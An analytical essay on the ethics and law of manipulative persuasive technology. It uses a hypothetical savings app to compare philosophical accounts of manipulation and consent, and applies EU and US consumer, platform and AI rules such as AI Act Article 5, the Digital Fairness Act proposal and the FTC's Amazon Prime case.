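Brey's conditions are meant for devices that one party imposes on another, and they fit less well when the user asks for the restriction. Suppose a woman who sleeps badly installs an app that locks her phone from eleven at night until seven in the morning. At half past eleven she wants to read the news and can't. This is force on Lucas's definition, because the app prevents her from doing something she is trying to do, but it would be odd to demand a public vote on it.

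Philosophers call this self-binding, and the classic example is Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. When he begged the sailors to untie him, they were right to refuse.

Brey uses the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, the absence of interference by others, and positive freedom, being one's own master. Nelson Mandela had little negative freedom in his prison cell but much positive freedom. Similarly, the phone lock takes away some of the woman's negative freedom for eight hours but may give her more control over her life. In this case the woman herself has said what her better self wants, but the argument would be dangerous if other people used it, because anyone can claim to know what someone else's better self wants.

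Jacobs holds that users must be able to withdraw their consent easily at any time, and that this takes priority over keeping them persistent. Applied strictly, this rule would prohibit the phone lock, since a lock that opened on request at half past eleven would be useless. But the rule is meant to ensure that people use a technology voluntarily, and a short delay need not defeat that. The woman could cancel the lock at breakfast for all later nights, and the app could always allow emergency calls. A lock that she could cancel only after a year would be much harder to justify, because in that time she might change jobs, have a child or change her mind.

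Version C's users never asked for its six screens, even though the screens also protect a long-term plan from a passing impulse. If the app let new users choose between one screen and six, those who chose six because they knew they were impulsive would have little reason to complain.

### Always wrong, or wrong unless something excuses it

Few philosophers agree with Jacobs that manipulation is never permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If manipulation were wrong whatever the consequences, the interrogator ought to let the bomb explode.

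A more moderate view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, which means there is always a moral reason against it, but other considerations can outweigh that reason. Another is that manipulation is presumptively wrong, which means we should assume it is wrong, but some circumstances cancel the objection completely. The philosopher Marcia Baron defends a combination of the two. The views have different implications for the interrogator and for a player who bluffs at poker.

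| View of manipulation | Manipulating the terrorist | Bluffing at poker |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong on balance | Wrong | Wrong |
| Always pro tanto wrong | Justified, but an equally effective honest method would be better | Something counts against it, even if the pleasure of the game outweighs that |
| Presumptively wrong | Not wrong at all if the emergency cancels the objection | Not wrong at all |
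| Combined view | Justified, but an equally effective honest method would be better | Not wrong at all |

The combined view gives the most natural answers. In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer (2024) explains the difference as one between exceptions and exemptions. Someone who breaks a promise to save many lives has made a justified exception and still owes the other person an apology. A boxer who knocks out an opponent is exempt from the usual rule against hitting people and owes no apology. A good result therefore does not make a designer's manipulative method harmless, and if an honest method would have worked as well, the designer should have used it.

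Cohen rejects even a presumption against manipulation. He denies both that all manipulation shares some feature that makes it wrong and that it is typically bad. People constantly use non-rational influence to calm each other's insecurities and get through awkward moments, and Cohen thinks cooperation would suffer without this "social lubricant".

Cohen is surely right that much influence of this kind is good. A host who seats a nervous guest beside the friendliest person at the table has done nothing wrong. But most people would not call the host manipulative, so the disagreement is partly about how broadly to use the word. However we use it, we still need to know why some influence of this kind is bad.

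### Harm

Harm to the target is the simplest explanation of why manipulation is wrong, but it seems incomplete. Manipulation can draw people into abusive relationships or make them buy things they can't afford. Yet some manipulation benefits its target and still seems wrong. Pointing out that nudged people end up healthier doesn't settle the debate about nudges.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) attributes a partial answer to welfarists, who judge acts by their effects on people's well-being. Manipulators replace other people's choices about their lives with their own, and they usually know less about those lives than the people living them. The makers of version D may believe that everybody should save more, but they don't know which users have expensive debts or a sick parent to support. On this argument, manipulation for people's own good is risky as a general practice, even if it often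 turns out well.

This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't cover cases where the manipulator knows the target's situation perfectly. A wife who tricks her husband into seeing a doctor about a lump may be sure he needs to go, and he may still resent the trick after the doctor has saved his life.

### Loss of autonomy

The husband might say that he had a right to make the decision himself. Many philosophers likewise hold that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. Sarah Buss objects that manipulators do not take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually rely on it. She also denies that autonomous people would always refuse to be manipulated, because much manipulation is benign or even valuable. Her main example is courtship, in which people often conceal their eagerness or stage situations to make someone fall in love with them.

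Defenders of the appeal to autonomy can reply that autonomy requires more than making a choice. A traveller who asks the way to the station and is sent to the harbour makes every choice on the route, but does not reach the place she chose. They can also say that the manipulation people welcome in courtship is not wrongful. The first reply seems stronger. The second is true of some flirting, but it assumes a way of telling wrongful manipulation from other kinds, which the appeal to autonomy was supposed to provide.

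The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case. A woman has decided, after careful thought, to leave an abusive partner. When she is tempted to go back, a friend manipulates her into staying away. This seems to support her autonomy, yet it would have been better if the friend had found an honest way to help. Defenders of the autonomy view can say that the friend reduces her autonomy briefly to protect it in the long run. That would explain both why the manipulation was justified and why there was still a reason against it.

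### Using a person's own judgement as a tool

Claudia Mills offers a different explanation. She says manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful to them as a good one if it gets the result. On this view, manipulation is wrong because it means operating a person like a machine. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means.

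Kant's ideal of a rational person may be so intellectual that any appeal to feeling would count as disrespect. Massimo Renzo's version of the Kantian view largely avoids this problem because he defines manipulation as interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, which an appeal to feeling need not do. On his account, manipulation is wrong because manipulators use the target's own reasoning for their own ends, as Iago does with Othello's.

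Renzo applies the account even when the manipulator is pursuing the target's own goals. The friend of the woman who left her partner wants what she decided on, but in Renzo's view the friend still does not treat her as someone free to choose whether and how to pursue her goals. This argument is convincing if she never asked for such help. But if she had told the friend beforehand, "If I start to weaken, say anything you have to," then she chose how to pursue her goal, much as the woman with the phone lock did, and it is no longer clear that the friend is imposing anything.

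### Is the wrong always something else?

The philosopher Sophie Gibert thinks all these explanations are mistaken. According to the summary printed in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong when and because it infringes some other right against interference, not because it impairs or bypasses a person's reasoning.

Parmer reports the cases Gibert relies on. In one, a saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first so that the sweaters will seem cheap. In another, a basketball player taunts an opponent into taking risky shots. Both make somebody reason worse, but Gibert's intuition is that neither wrongs anyone. She also thinks a negotiator may flatter the other side, but may not dig up a shameful secret to unsettle them. She can explain the difference by their right to privacy.

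Parmer objects that many people do condemn such tactics, and that sports have penalties for some of them. Where the tactics are acceptable, he thinks the conventions of the game or the market exempt them, as the rules of boxing exempt punches. He also doubts that Gibert can always find another right. In one of her cases, Molly wants to go out with Tom, who is short. She tells him truthfully that her friend Sue has only dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds it arbitrary to accept that right but deny a right not to be manipulated.

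A fuller theory of rights could make the answer less arbitrary. In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas (2026) argues that people have a right against interference with their minds, like the one they have for their bodies. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), this right protects people from actions that significantly change their mental states through processes insensitive to the relevant reasons. It would cover version D if the timing of the messages increased a user's fear of poverty regardless of her actual prospects. But if Gibert adopted this right, her view would come close to the one she rejects, because the right concerns influence that does not respond to reasons.

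Her proposal still helps a reviewer find specific complaints. For example, Version D may violate users' privacy by detecting their anxiety without permission, which would be wrong whether or not the messages manipulate anyone. The proposal is less convincing as a complete explanation, because a user who willingly shared the data would still have a complaint, though not about privacy, if the app then used it to frighten her.

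### Helping people do what they want to do

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. Designers of persuasive technology often defend a milder form, in which the system only helps users reach goals they already have. This answers the objection that a company is imposing its values on people. An app that pushes a smoker to quit is easier to defend if the smoker already wants to.

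The defence depends on knowing what the goal is. Suppose Maria signs up for version D because she wants to save 200 euros a month and is saving only 50. After six months of well-timed messages, she is saving 350 and has stopped heating her bedroom. The makers can cite her goal to defend the first 150 euros of the increase, but not the remaining 150.

Designers can also be too quick to assume that a choice they would advise against is a mistake. Sarah Skwire accused two economists of contempt for poorer people's decisions because, in her view, they treated choices they thought irrational as evidence of manipulation. A father who spends his spare 50 euros on a school trip instead of his pension may have weighed the two properly.

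Sunstein (2023) argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that the objections to manipulation grow stronger as the manipulator's motives become more self-interested and as the manipulator succeeds more in bypassing deliberation. If the app charges a percentage of the money it holds, its makers profit from every euro Maria adds, including those she would have done better to spend on heating. A high success rate also strengthens the objection to version D if the messages succeed by reaching users who are too anxious to deliberate.

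### Agreeing to the goal and agreeing to the method

Maria wanted to save more, but that did not give the makers permission to do whatever would help her save. A patient who wants to get well has not agreed to an operation, and a man who wants to lose weight has not agreed to let his wife padlock the fridge. In Parmer's similar example about rights, letting a guest into the house does not give the guest permission to destroy the furniture.

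Jacobs therefore asks for separate consent to four things. Applied to Maria, they show how little her original agreement covered.

| What needs consent | What Maria agreed to | What version D does |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Saving 200 euros a month | Raises her saving to 350 |
| The persuasive tools | "Personalised tips" | Selects whichever message gets her to act |
| The individual interactions | Notifications | Sends them when she seems anxious |
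| The use of data | "Improving the service" | Uses signs of her mood to time the messages |

Jacobs's proposal, which draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, would have the app ask a short question about each item, with the answers "yes", "no" and "more info". For the notifications, an honest question would be "May we message you when you seem anxious, because you are more likely to save then?" There is good reason to ask this, because many users would probably refuse.

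Such a procedure has weaknesses. Jacobs concedes that people often click "OK" without reading. Maria may also agree under pressure, for example if her employer supplies the app and charges employees who stop using it. Ligthart and colleagues think that valid consent partly waives a person's right to mental liberty, but that outside pressure makes it doubtful whether the consent is valid. Version D could also obtain her consent through the very method she is supposed to be judging, by asking when she is anxious or sending a frightening message whenever she tries to withdraw it.

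These weaknesses are reasons for the makers to ask Maria properly, at a calm moment, and to let her change her answer without sending her messages designed to stop her. If she understands the question and says yes, she is using the app to influence herself, like the woman with the phone lock. She has then agreed to the timing, but not to false messages or the extra 150 euros. If she says no, the makers can still send her accurate reminders on the day she is paid.

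## How the law draws the line

Suppose Maria complains to a regulator that version D sent her messages when she seemed anxious. Depending on the law, the regulator might have to establish whether the messages impaired her decision, whether they misled her, or how much harm they did. Hardly any of these laws would require Maria to prove that she had felt pushed, and the survey in which 95 in 100 users reported no pressure would not clear the app's makers.

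### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans the sale, supply and use of an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. **Technique:** the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. **Distortion:** these techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to.
3. **Impaired decision:** they do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have done.
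4. **Harm:** the result causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines explaining these terms. It describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice and sounds hidden under other sounds. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, manipulative and deceptive techniques were added to the text later, after the European Parliament proposed amendments. A technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or weakness. The Commission's examples include background sounds that make users anxious and messages tailored to one person's vulnerabilities.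 Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, extends the ban to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, so lawmakers did not have to decide whether all manipulation is hidden. If the other conditions were met, the ban could protect both the teenager who sees an ordinary advertisement for skin cream and Zaire, who knew why she kept seeing baby products.

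The ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate, because the Commission reads "purposefully" more broadly than its ordinary meaning. For example, a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because human feedback rewarded them. The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is merely incidental, provided the company took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was likely. This reading is close to the view that software manipulates when its designers were careless. Under it, the makers of version D could not defend themselves by saying that the learning system chose the messages.

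Effectiveness can be evidence of distortion, because it shows that some people took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. But version A's accurate projection is just as effective and may improve people's ability to decide, so a regulator would still have to show impairment. In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. Users of version D know their options but not why the messages arrive when they do.

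Regulators normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. When a system tailors its influence to individuals, as version D does, they may instead consider the effect on a specific person.

Harm is the hardest element to establish against version D. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and tells regulators to consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Maria has stopped heating her bedroom to save an extra 150 euros a month. A regulator might well decide that the harm is not significant if she is healthy and can withdraw the money tomorrow. If she has a lung disease and the money is locked away until she retires, the case for significant harm is much stronger.

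The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce it since August 2025. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the ban about a year after the guidelines came out, no authority had announced any action under it. Nobody yet knows how strictly regulators or courts will apply these tests.

### Age, disability and poverty

Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. A regulator must again show distortion and significant harm, but need not show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that the vulnerability already reduces that ability.

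One of its examples is an AI toy that rewards children with praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing the furniture. Another is a system that aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. We would not expect the child or the borrower to complain about pressure, because the child is having fun and the borrower may be relieved that somebody has offered a loan.

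The list of vulnerabilities is narrower than it looks. Over-indebtedness can count as a specific economic situation, but the Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it. The same reasoning would presumably exclude ordinary anxiety. Article 5(1)(b) could therefore cover a version of the app that singled out people in debt, but a version that singled out anxious people would have to come under Article 5(1)(a).

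The guidelines also exclude software that is merely inaccessible. If a blind user could not get through version C's six screens, the Commission would not call it exploitation unless the makers were targeting blind people. Accessibility laws may still protect that user.

### Lawful persuasion

The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which it describes as transparent and respectful of autonomy. A persuasive system may appeal to "reason and emotions", but it should give relevant and accurate information, explain its aims and how it works, and leave people able to evaluate what they are told. This description is much closer to Jacobs's broad definition of persuasion than to the narrow one.

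Two of the Commission's examples involve systems that detect emotions. In the first, a company analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to support them better, which counts as persuasion. In the second, a company analyses emotions secretly and offers more expensive products when a customer is most likely to buy, which counts as manipulation. Like the second company, Version D hides its timing, but it promotes saving instead of spending.

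Consent can change whether a system counts as manipulative. The Commission imagines a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language, and says it isn't manipulative if it operates openly and users freely agree to it. By the same reasoning, version D would not be manipulative if Maria had freely agreed to the timing of its messages.

The Commission also places outside the ban a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. It reasons that some temporary discomfort is not significant harm and that the health benefits outweigh it. The example does not mention consent, and a smoker might reasonably object to subliminal messages even if they worked. A manipulative system can be lawful under Article 5 because it is harmless or beneficial, so falling outside the ban is weak evidence that a system respects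 its users.

### Pressure in consumer law

One important EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, does refer to pressure. It bans misleading and aggressive practices by traders. Aggressive practices include harassment, coercion and "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer, even without force or threats, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. This resembles the philosophers' view of manipulation as pressure short of coercion.

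The EU's Court of Justice considered such pressure in a 2019 case about the phone company Orange Polska. Couriers brought contracts to customers' homes, and customers had to decide whether to sign while the courier was there. The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if the courier's behaviour made customers uncomfortable or confused their thinking about the decision, for example by insisting that a delay would mean worse terms.

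Discomfort and confusion can both help to prove undue influence, and a confused customer may feel relaxed. The test concerns the average consumer, whom the law treats as reasonably well informed and observant, though the Court accepted in 2024 that this consumer may be subject to cognitive biases. As the European Commission points out, the test is not statistical, so a regulator doesn't have to show that some percentage of customers gave in, and a trader cannot refute the charge merely by showing that most customers were content.

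The directive also requires courts to consider the timing and persistence of the trader's conduct, whether the trader exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, and whether there were burdensome or disproportionate obstacles to ending a contract. Version C's six screens are plausibly such obstacles. The timing of version D's messages would count too, though everyday worry about money may not be a serious enough misfortune.

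True statements can break the rules on misleading practices if a trader presents them in a way that distorts people's decisions. For example, a court could rule that the message about average savings that won the savings app's A/B test was misleading, even though nobody meant it to be. The court would not need proof that the message changed anyone's behaviour, only that it was likely to affect the average consumer's decision. Nor would it have to find significant harm, so the message could break consumer law without coming near the AI Act's threshold.

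### Dark patterns on platforms and elsewhere

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It names three practices on which the Commission may issue guidance: giving one choice more prominence, repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice, and making it harder to leave a service than to join.

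All three would usefully describe dark patterns in a savings app, but Article 25 would probably not apply to the app because the article covers only online platforms. The law defines these as services that store their users' information and make it public, such as social networks or marketplaces. Article 25 also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers.

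The Commission proposed to close this gap on 11 November 2026 with the Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would ban designs that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. An annex would list designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to this part of the list without a new law. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the banned practices would include false claims that a product has almost sold out. The ban would therefore cover a false message about the last three trial memberships, even if customers felt cheerful after reading it.

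The proposal would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the main reason for this change is enforcement, since the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. Under the regulation, the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. The Parliament and the member states' governments had not taken positions when the proposal appeared, and the rules would not apply until twelve months after the final law entered into force.

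Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome a proposed provision clarifying that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". A design could then be unfair because it keeps people using a service, even if they stay out of inertia and never buy anything or try to leave.

The proposal is weaker against influence like version D's. Its limits on personalised advertising protect minors and restrict the use of sensitive data, such as health data. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this ban is missing from the article on advertising. A regulator would have to rely on the general ban on manipulative interfaces, and might have to decide whether the timing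 of a message is part of an interface's design.

### Amazon Prime

American law addresses the same problem through specific duties. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership for faster delivery and other benefits. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent. Amazon's checkout pages showed a prominent button that signed shoppers up for Prime, while the option to buy without joining was harder to find.

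Cancelling Amazon Prime took more effort than joining. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the process.

The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. This law covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying, which makes continued payment the default. The seller must do three things:

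- disclose all the important terms clearly before taking the customer's billing details;
- get the customer's express informed consent before charging them;
- provide a simple way to stop the charges.

A court can check these duties by examining the pages and the order in which customers see them. The test does not depend on how customers felt. Someone who joined Prime without realising it would have felt no pressure, but is the clearest victim of a failure to obtain consent.

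On 17 September 2025, days before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty, refund customers $1.5 billion, show a clear button for declining Prime, and make cancelling easy.

Some customers received automatic refunds if they had joined through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any twelve-month period. Low use is only rough evidence that a person did not mean to join, since people also forget about memberships they wanted. But the company already has records of use, so customers don't have to remember years later how a checkout page made them feel.

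If version C charged American users a monthly fee, its makers would struggle to argue that six screens are a simple way to stop paying. The statute probably wouldn't apply if the app only moved users' own money into their own savings accounts, because such a transfer isn't a charge for goods or services. Specific duties are easier to enforce than a general ban on manipulation, but they are also easier for designers to avoid.

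### Addictive design

Users may enjoy an addictive feature and later regret the hours they lost to it. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission pointed to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It argued that a constant supply of new videos can put people on "autopilot"; people in that state are unlikely to report feeling pushed.

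In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Negligence depends on whether a company failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure contributed to the harm. A plaintiff can win without showing that anyone pressured her, but she must show that the design injured her.

EU lawmakers may soon regulate addictive design by name. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, report that two Commission proposals, the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, says that act would let users turn off addictive features.

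Domínguez de Olazábal objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal still leaves too much to users. The evidence on defaults supports this objection if the features stay on until users switch them off.

### Small harms to many people

The main criticism of the AI Act's ban is that it misses manipulation that does little damage to each person. Suppose an AI shopping assistant manipulates ten million people into overpaying by 4 euros each. They lose 40 million euros altogether, but no one person's loss is significant. The Commission tells regulators to consider how many people a system harms, but it also says the effects on individuals must be significant in each case, so adding up small losses would not be enough.

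In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut and colleagues note that Article 5 defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, whereas they also count the process as harmful because it subverts people's ability to reason. They add that small harms to individuals may amount to a large harm to society. The figures for the Digital Fairness Act suggest how this can happen. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission estimates that the Act's measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about 30 euros for each of the roughly 450 million people in the EU.

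Defenders of the threshold reply that a ban without it would cover ordinary advertising. Many advertisements play on envy or the wish to belong, and some change what people buy. Recital 29 says that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law should not, in themselves, count as harmful manipulation. A large company can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission gives the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

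Other laws show that the threshold is not the only way to protect advertisers.

| Rule | Whose conduct it covers | Harm required | Role of felt pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Suppliers and professional users of AI | Significant harm, actual or likely | None |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Traders dealing with consumers | None beyond a likely effect on a decision | Can help to prove undue influence |
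| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | None | None |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Traders with online interfaces | None | None |
| American law on online subscriptions | Sellers who treat silence as consent | None | None |
| FTC's general power over unfair practices | Most businesses | Substantial, but small harms to many people can count | None |

Advertising has survived two decades under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has no threshold of significant harm. Even if lawmakers removed the threshold from Article 5(1)(a), a regulator would still have to show a banned technique and an appreciably impaired decision, and most advertisements would not meet at least one of those conditions. The American rule on unfair practices is a compromise that requires harm but lets the FTC add up small losses, so the 40 million euros would count.

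The defenders are right that terms such as "manipulative" are vague, and that vague rules with large fines may deter companies from harmless designs. They can also say that consumer law already covers the shopping assistant, but this doesn't address influence outside commerce. Suppose a campaign group's chatbot uses exaggerated fears to shift people's views on a new policy. Nobody buys anything, so consumer law doesn't apply, and each person has lost only a fair chance to make up their mind. EU rules on political advertising restrict how campaigns target people, but a chatbot can exaggerate without targeting anyone.

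### A right against manipulation

Some legal scholars would give people a right not to be manipulated instead of relying only on duties for companies. Sunstein thinks this moral right exists, but worries that a general legal right would be too vague and broad. He proposes starting with specific practices because he sees some manipulation as a form of theft. When a company gets people to pay for something unknowingly, it takes their money much as a thief does, even if it never lies.

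The comparison with theft fits the Prime case well and suits a list of banned designs like the one in the Digital Fairness Act. It is less helpful against version D, because the money stays in Maria's account. She can instead say that the app interfered with how she made up her mind.

A right to mental liberty would address that complaint more directly. Ligthart and colleagues describe it as a right against certain kinds of interference with one's mind, and argue that existing European human rights law leaves its extent unclear. Faraoni argues for a similar "right to mental self-determination". On this view, privacy protects information about a person, and freedom of thought and expression protects the thoughts a person already has. Neither clearly protects the process of forming a thought, which a system like version D influences.

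Such a right would need limits, since every conversation affects people's minds. Ligthart and colleagues suggest considering whether an influence engages a person's reason, whether the person can resist it, and whether it works through psychological channels instead of acting directly on the brain, as a drug does. These considerations can conflict. Version D uses ordinary messages that a user can close with one tap, which counts in its favour, but their timing gives nobody a reason to save.

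They also raise a difficulty about criminal justice, where courts might order offenders to use persuasive technology. It may be hard to explain why an app that tries to change an offender's attitudes would infringe mental liberty if a prison sentence or a compulsory treatment programme does not. One could conclude that the app is acceptable, or that the older punishments need a better justification than they usually get. A company selling a savings app can't appeal to crime prevention, so it would find the same influence harder to justify than a court would.

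## What a review of a system's methods should examine

In a 1999 article that Jacobs calls influential, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander made an early attempt to say what reviewers should look at, dividing persuasion into motivations, methods and outcomes. Suppose three people each urge a stranger to eat more fruit. One wants to improve the stranger's life, another wants to sell the produce of the family farm, and the third hopes the stranger will eat something rotten. Their motivations differ, though all three encourage the same behaviour. If the first also exaggerates the dangers of a poor diet, the method is at fault although the motivation is kind. If the stranger has a rare allergy, the outcome may be terrible even though nobody is at fault.

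Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander think scrutiny of technology should centre on methods. People who persuade through software presumably have the same motivations as people who persuade in person, so the difference lies in how they do it. The software itself is never to blame. If a slot machine with an absorbing story leads people to gamble away their savings, the responsibility falls on those who built and bought it, and partly on the gamblers. Their principles for designers are, in summary:

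- **Motivations and outcomes:** designers should have no motive and seek no outcome that would be wrong without the technology, and they answer for every outcome they could reasonably predict.
- **Privacy:** they should respect users' privacy at least as much as their own, and systems that pass personal information to others need especially close scrutiny.
- **Disclosure:** they should reveal their motivations, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
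- **Accuracy:** a system must not misinform people in order to persuade them.
- **The golden rule:** designers should not try to persuade anyone of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

The accuracy principle has no exception for good causes. It rules out a bathroom scale that shows a teenage girl a weight below her real one, even if the makers hope to protect her from an eating disorder. The principle about outcomes is more lenient and covers only those a company can "reasonably predict." A company that never tests its product can predict very little, so the principle could reward ignorance unless "reasonably predict" includes whatever an ordinary test would have revealed.

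Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander suggest treating the principles as risk factors, so that a design becomes more suspect with each one it breaks. This is a sensible way to choose which products to review first, but a poor way to reach a verdict, because one serious breach, such as a lie about a fee, can be enough to condemn a design.

### Secrecy for a good cause

The exception to the disclosure principle rests on the worry that people who know how a system influences them will resist it and lose a benefit. Designers seldom seem to need this exception, at least for defaults. In experiments, most of them online, disclosing a nudge has not generally weakened it, as Bruns and colleagues found.

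*Defaults at Work* has since added evidence from a Belgian government office, where a researcher raised the adjustable desks to standing height each evening. The share of staff working standing up rose from 1.82 to 4.93 per cent before anyone had explained the change, and reached 11.25 per cent in a later phase, after an email had described its aim and method. The explanation may not have caused the further rise, because the later phase also added a sign asking people to leave the desks raised, and staff had already encountered raised desks. But the default clearly did not depend on secrecy, since the share standing did not fall once staff had been told about it.

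A shop may also disclose less than it appears to. In the field experiment *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, a shop rearranged its products to encourage healthy choices. Fruit sold about as well with a message saying that the shop wanted to help customers choose healthy food as it did without the message. The message disclosed the purpose of the nudge but not the rearrangement, so the result is little evidence of how customers behave when they know the method.

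The exception matters only where disclosure reduces an effect. Michaelsen describes an experiment in which people furnished an imaginary flat. Disclosing the default made them choose fewer luxury fittings but did not reduce their choice of environmentally friendly ones. In another experiment, disclosure made a message about what most people chose less effective at steering participants towards a risky lottery. Two artificial tasks cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that people use disclosure to resist influence when they have reason to distrust its aim. A seller of luxury fittings who invoked the exception would take that protection away.

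Some harmless methods fail if people think about them at the time. Suppose a clinic's app helps people stop biting their nails by sending them small puzzles. Labelling a puzzle "This is to take your mind off your nails" would defeat its purpose. But the clinic can explain the method when the patient installs the app, and then send the puzzles without comment. Michaelsen similarly distinguishes disclosing in public records that an authority uses nudges from pointing out each nudge as people meet it. The exception for such methods should therefore excuse silence only at the moment the method is applied.

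### Designers who are unlike their users

Jacobs objects that the golden rule works only if users resemble the designer. A designer with a relaxed attitude to food might be happy for an app to count her calories and compare her with her friends, and conclude that the same app is fine for everyone. The rule can also forbid too much. A contented smoker who would hate to be talked out of smoking could not build an app for people who want to quit.

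Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander partly anticipate this by supporting the rule with John Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing who in society you will be. A designer who might turn out to have an eating disorder would want the app to allow for it. This test is better than asking what the designer would like, but it still relies on the designer's imagination, and someone who has never had the disorder may not guess that a badge could make it worse.

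Designers and users also disagree about ordinary selling. In *Perceptions of Ethics in Persuasive User Interfaces*, Branch, Beaton and colleagues surveyed people at an American university about mock-up pages for choosing a snack. Some pages highlighted fruit and vegetables, and others highlighted less healthy snacks. The researchers then told people the motive behind the page and asked for their reactions.

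| Stated motive | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| To encourage healthy snacks | 44 | 37 | 19 |
| To help manufacturers sell snacks | 10 | 42 | 58 |

The researchers also interviewed 12 software professionals, nine of whom would work on persuasive technology under at least some conditions. Three argued that persuasion is acceptable, even expected, when it helps to sell a product. A developer who believes this can satisfy the golden rule while building something that many users resent. The developers were contacts of one of the researchers and the users came from one university, so the disagreement may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

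Another gap in the rule is that it covers what designers persuade people of, but not how they do it. The makers of version D, which sends messages when users seem anxious, may be glad to be persuaded to save. They should also ask themselves whether they would accept being persuaded when they are most anxious, and then ask users the same question.

### Users in a weak position

Jacobs distinguishes sources of vulnerability that come with being human, such as illness and the need for other people, from those that depend on a person's circumstances, such as poverty. A third, particularly awkward kind of vulnerability arises when an attempt to help someone makes them more vulnerable.

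Her example is Miriam, a fictional 88-year-old who lives alone and forgets her medicines. A pill bottle with a flashing cap reminds her to take them. If she agrees, the bottle can also send a record of missed doses to her relatives and carers. Miriam depends on these people, so she may not dare to refuse, and they may use the record to decide that she belongs in a nursing home. The danger comes from this reporting, not from the flashing cap, which is harmless. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's privacy principle requires particular scrutiny of features that report on users in this way.

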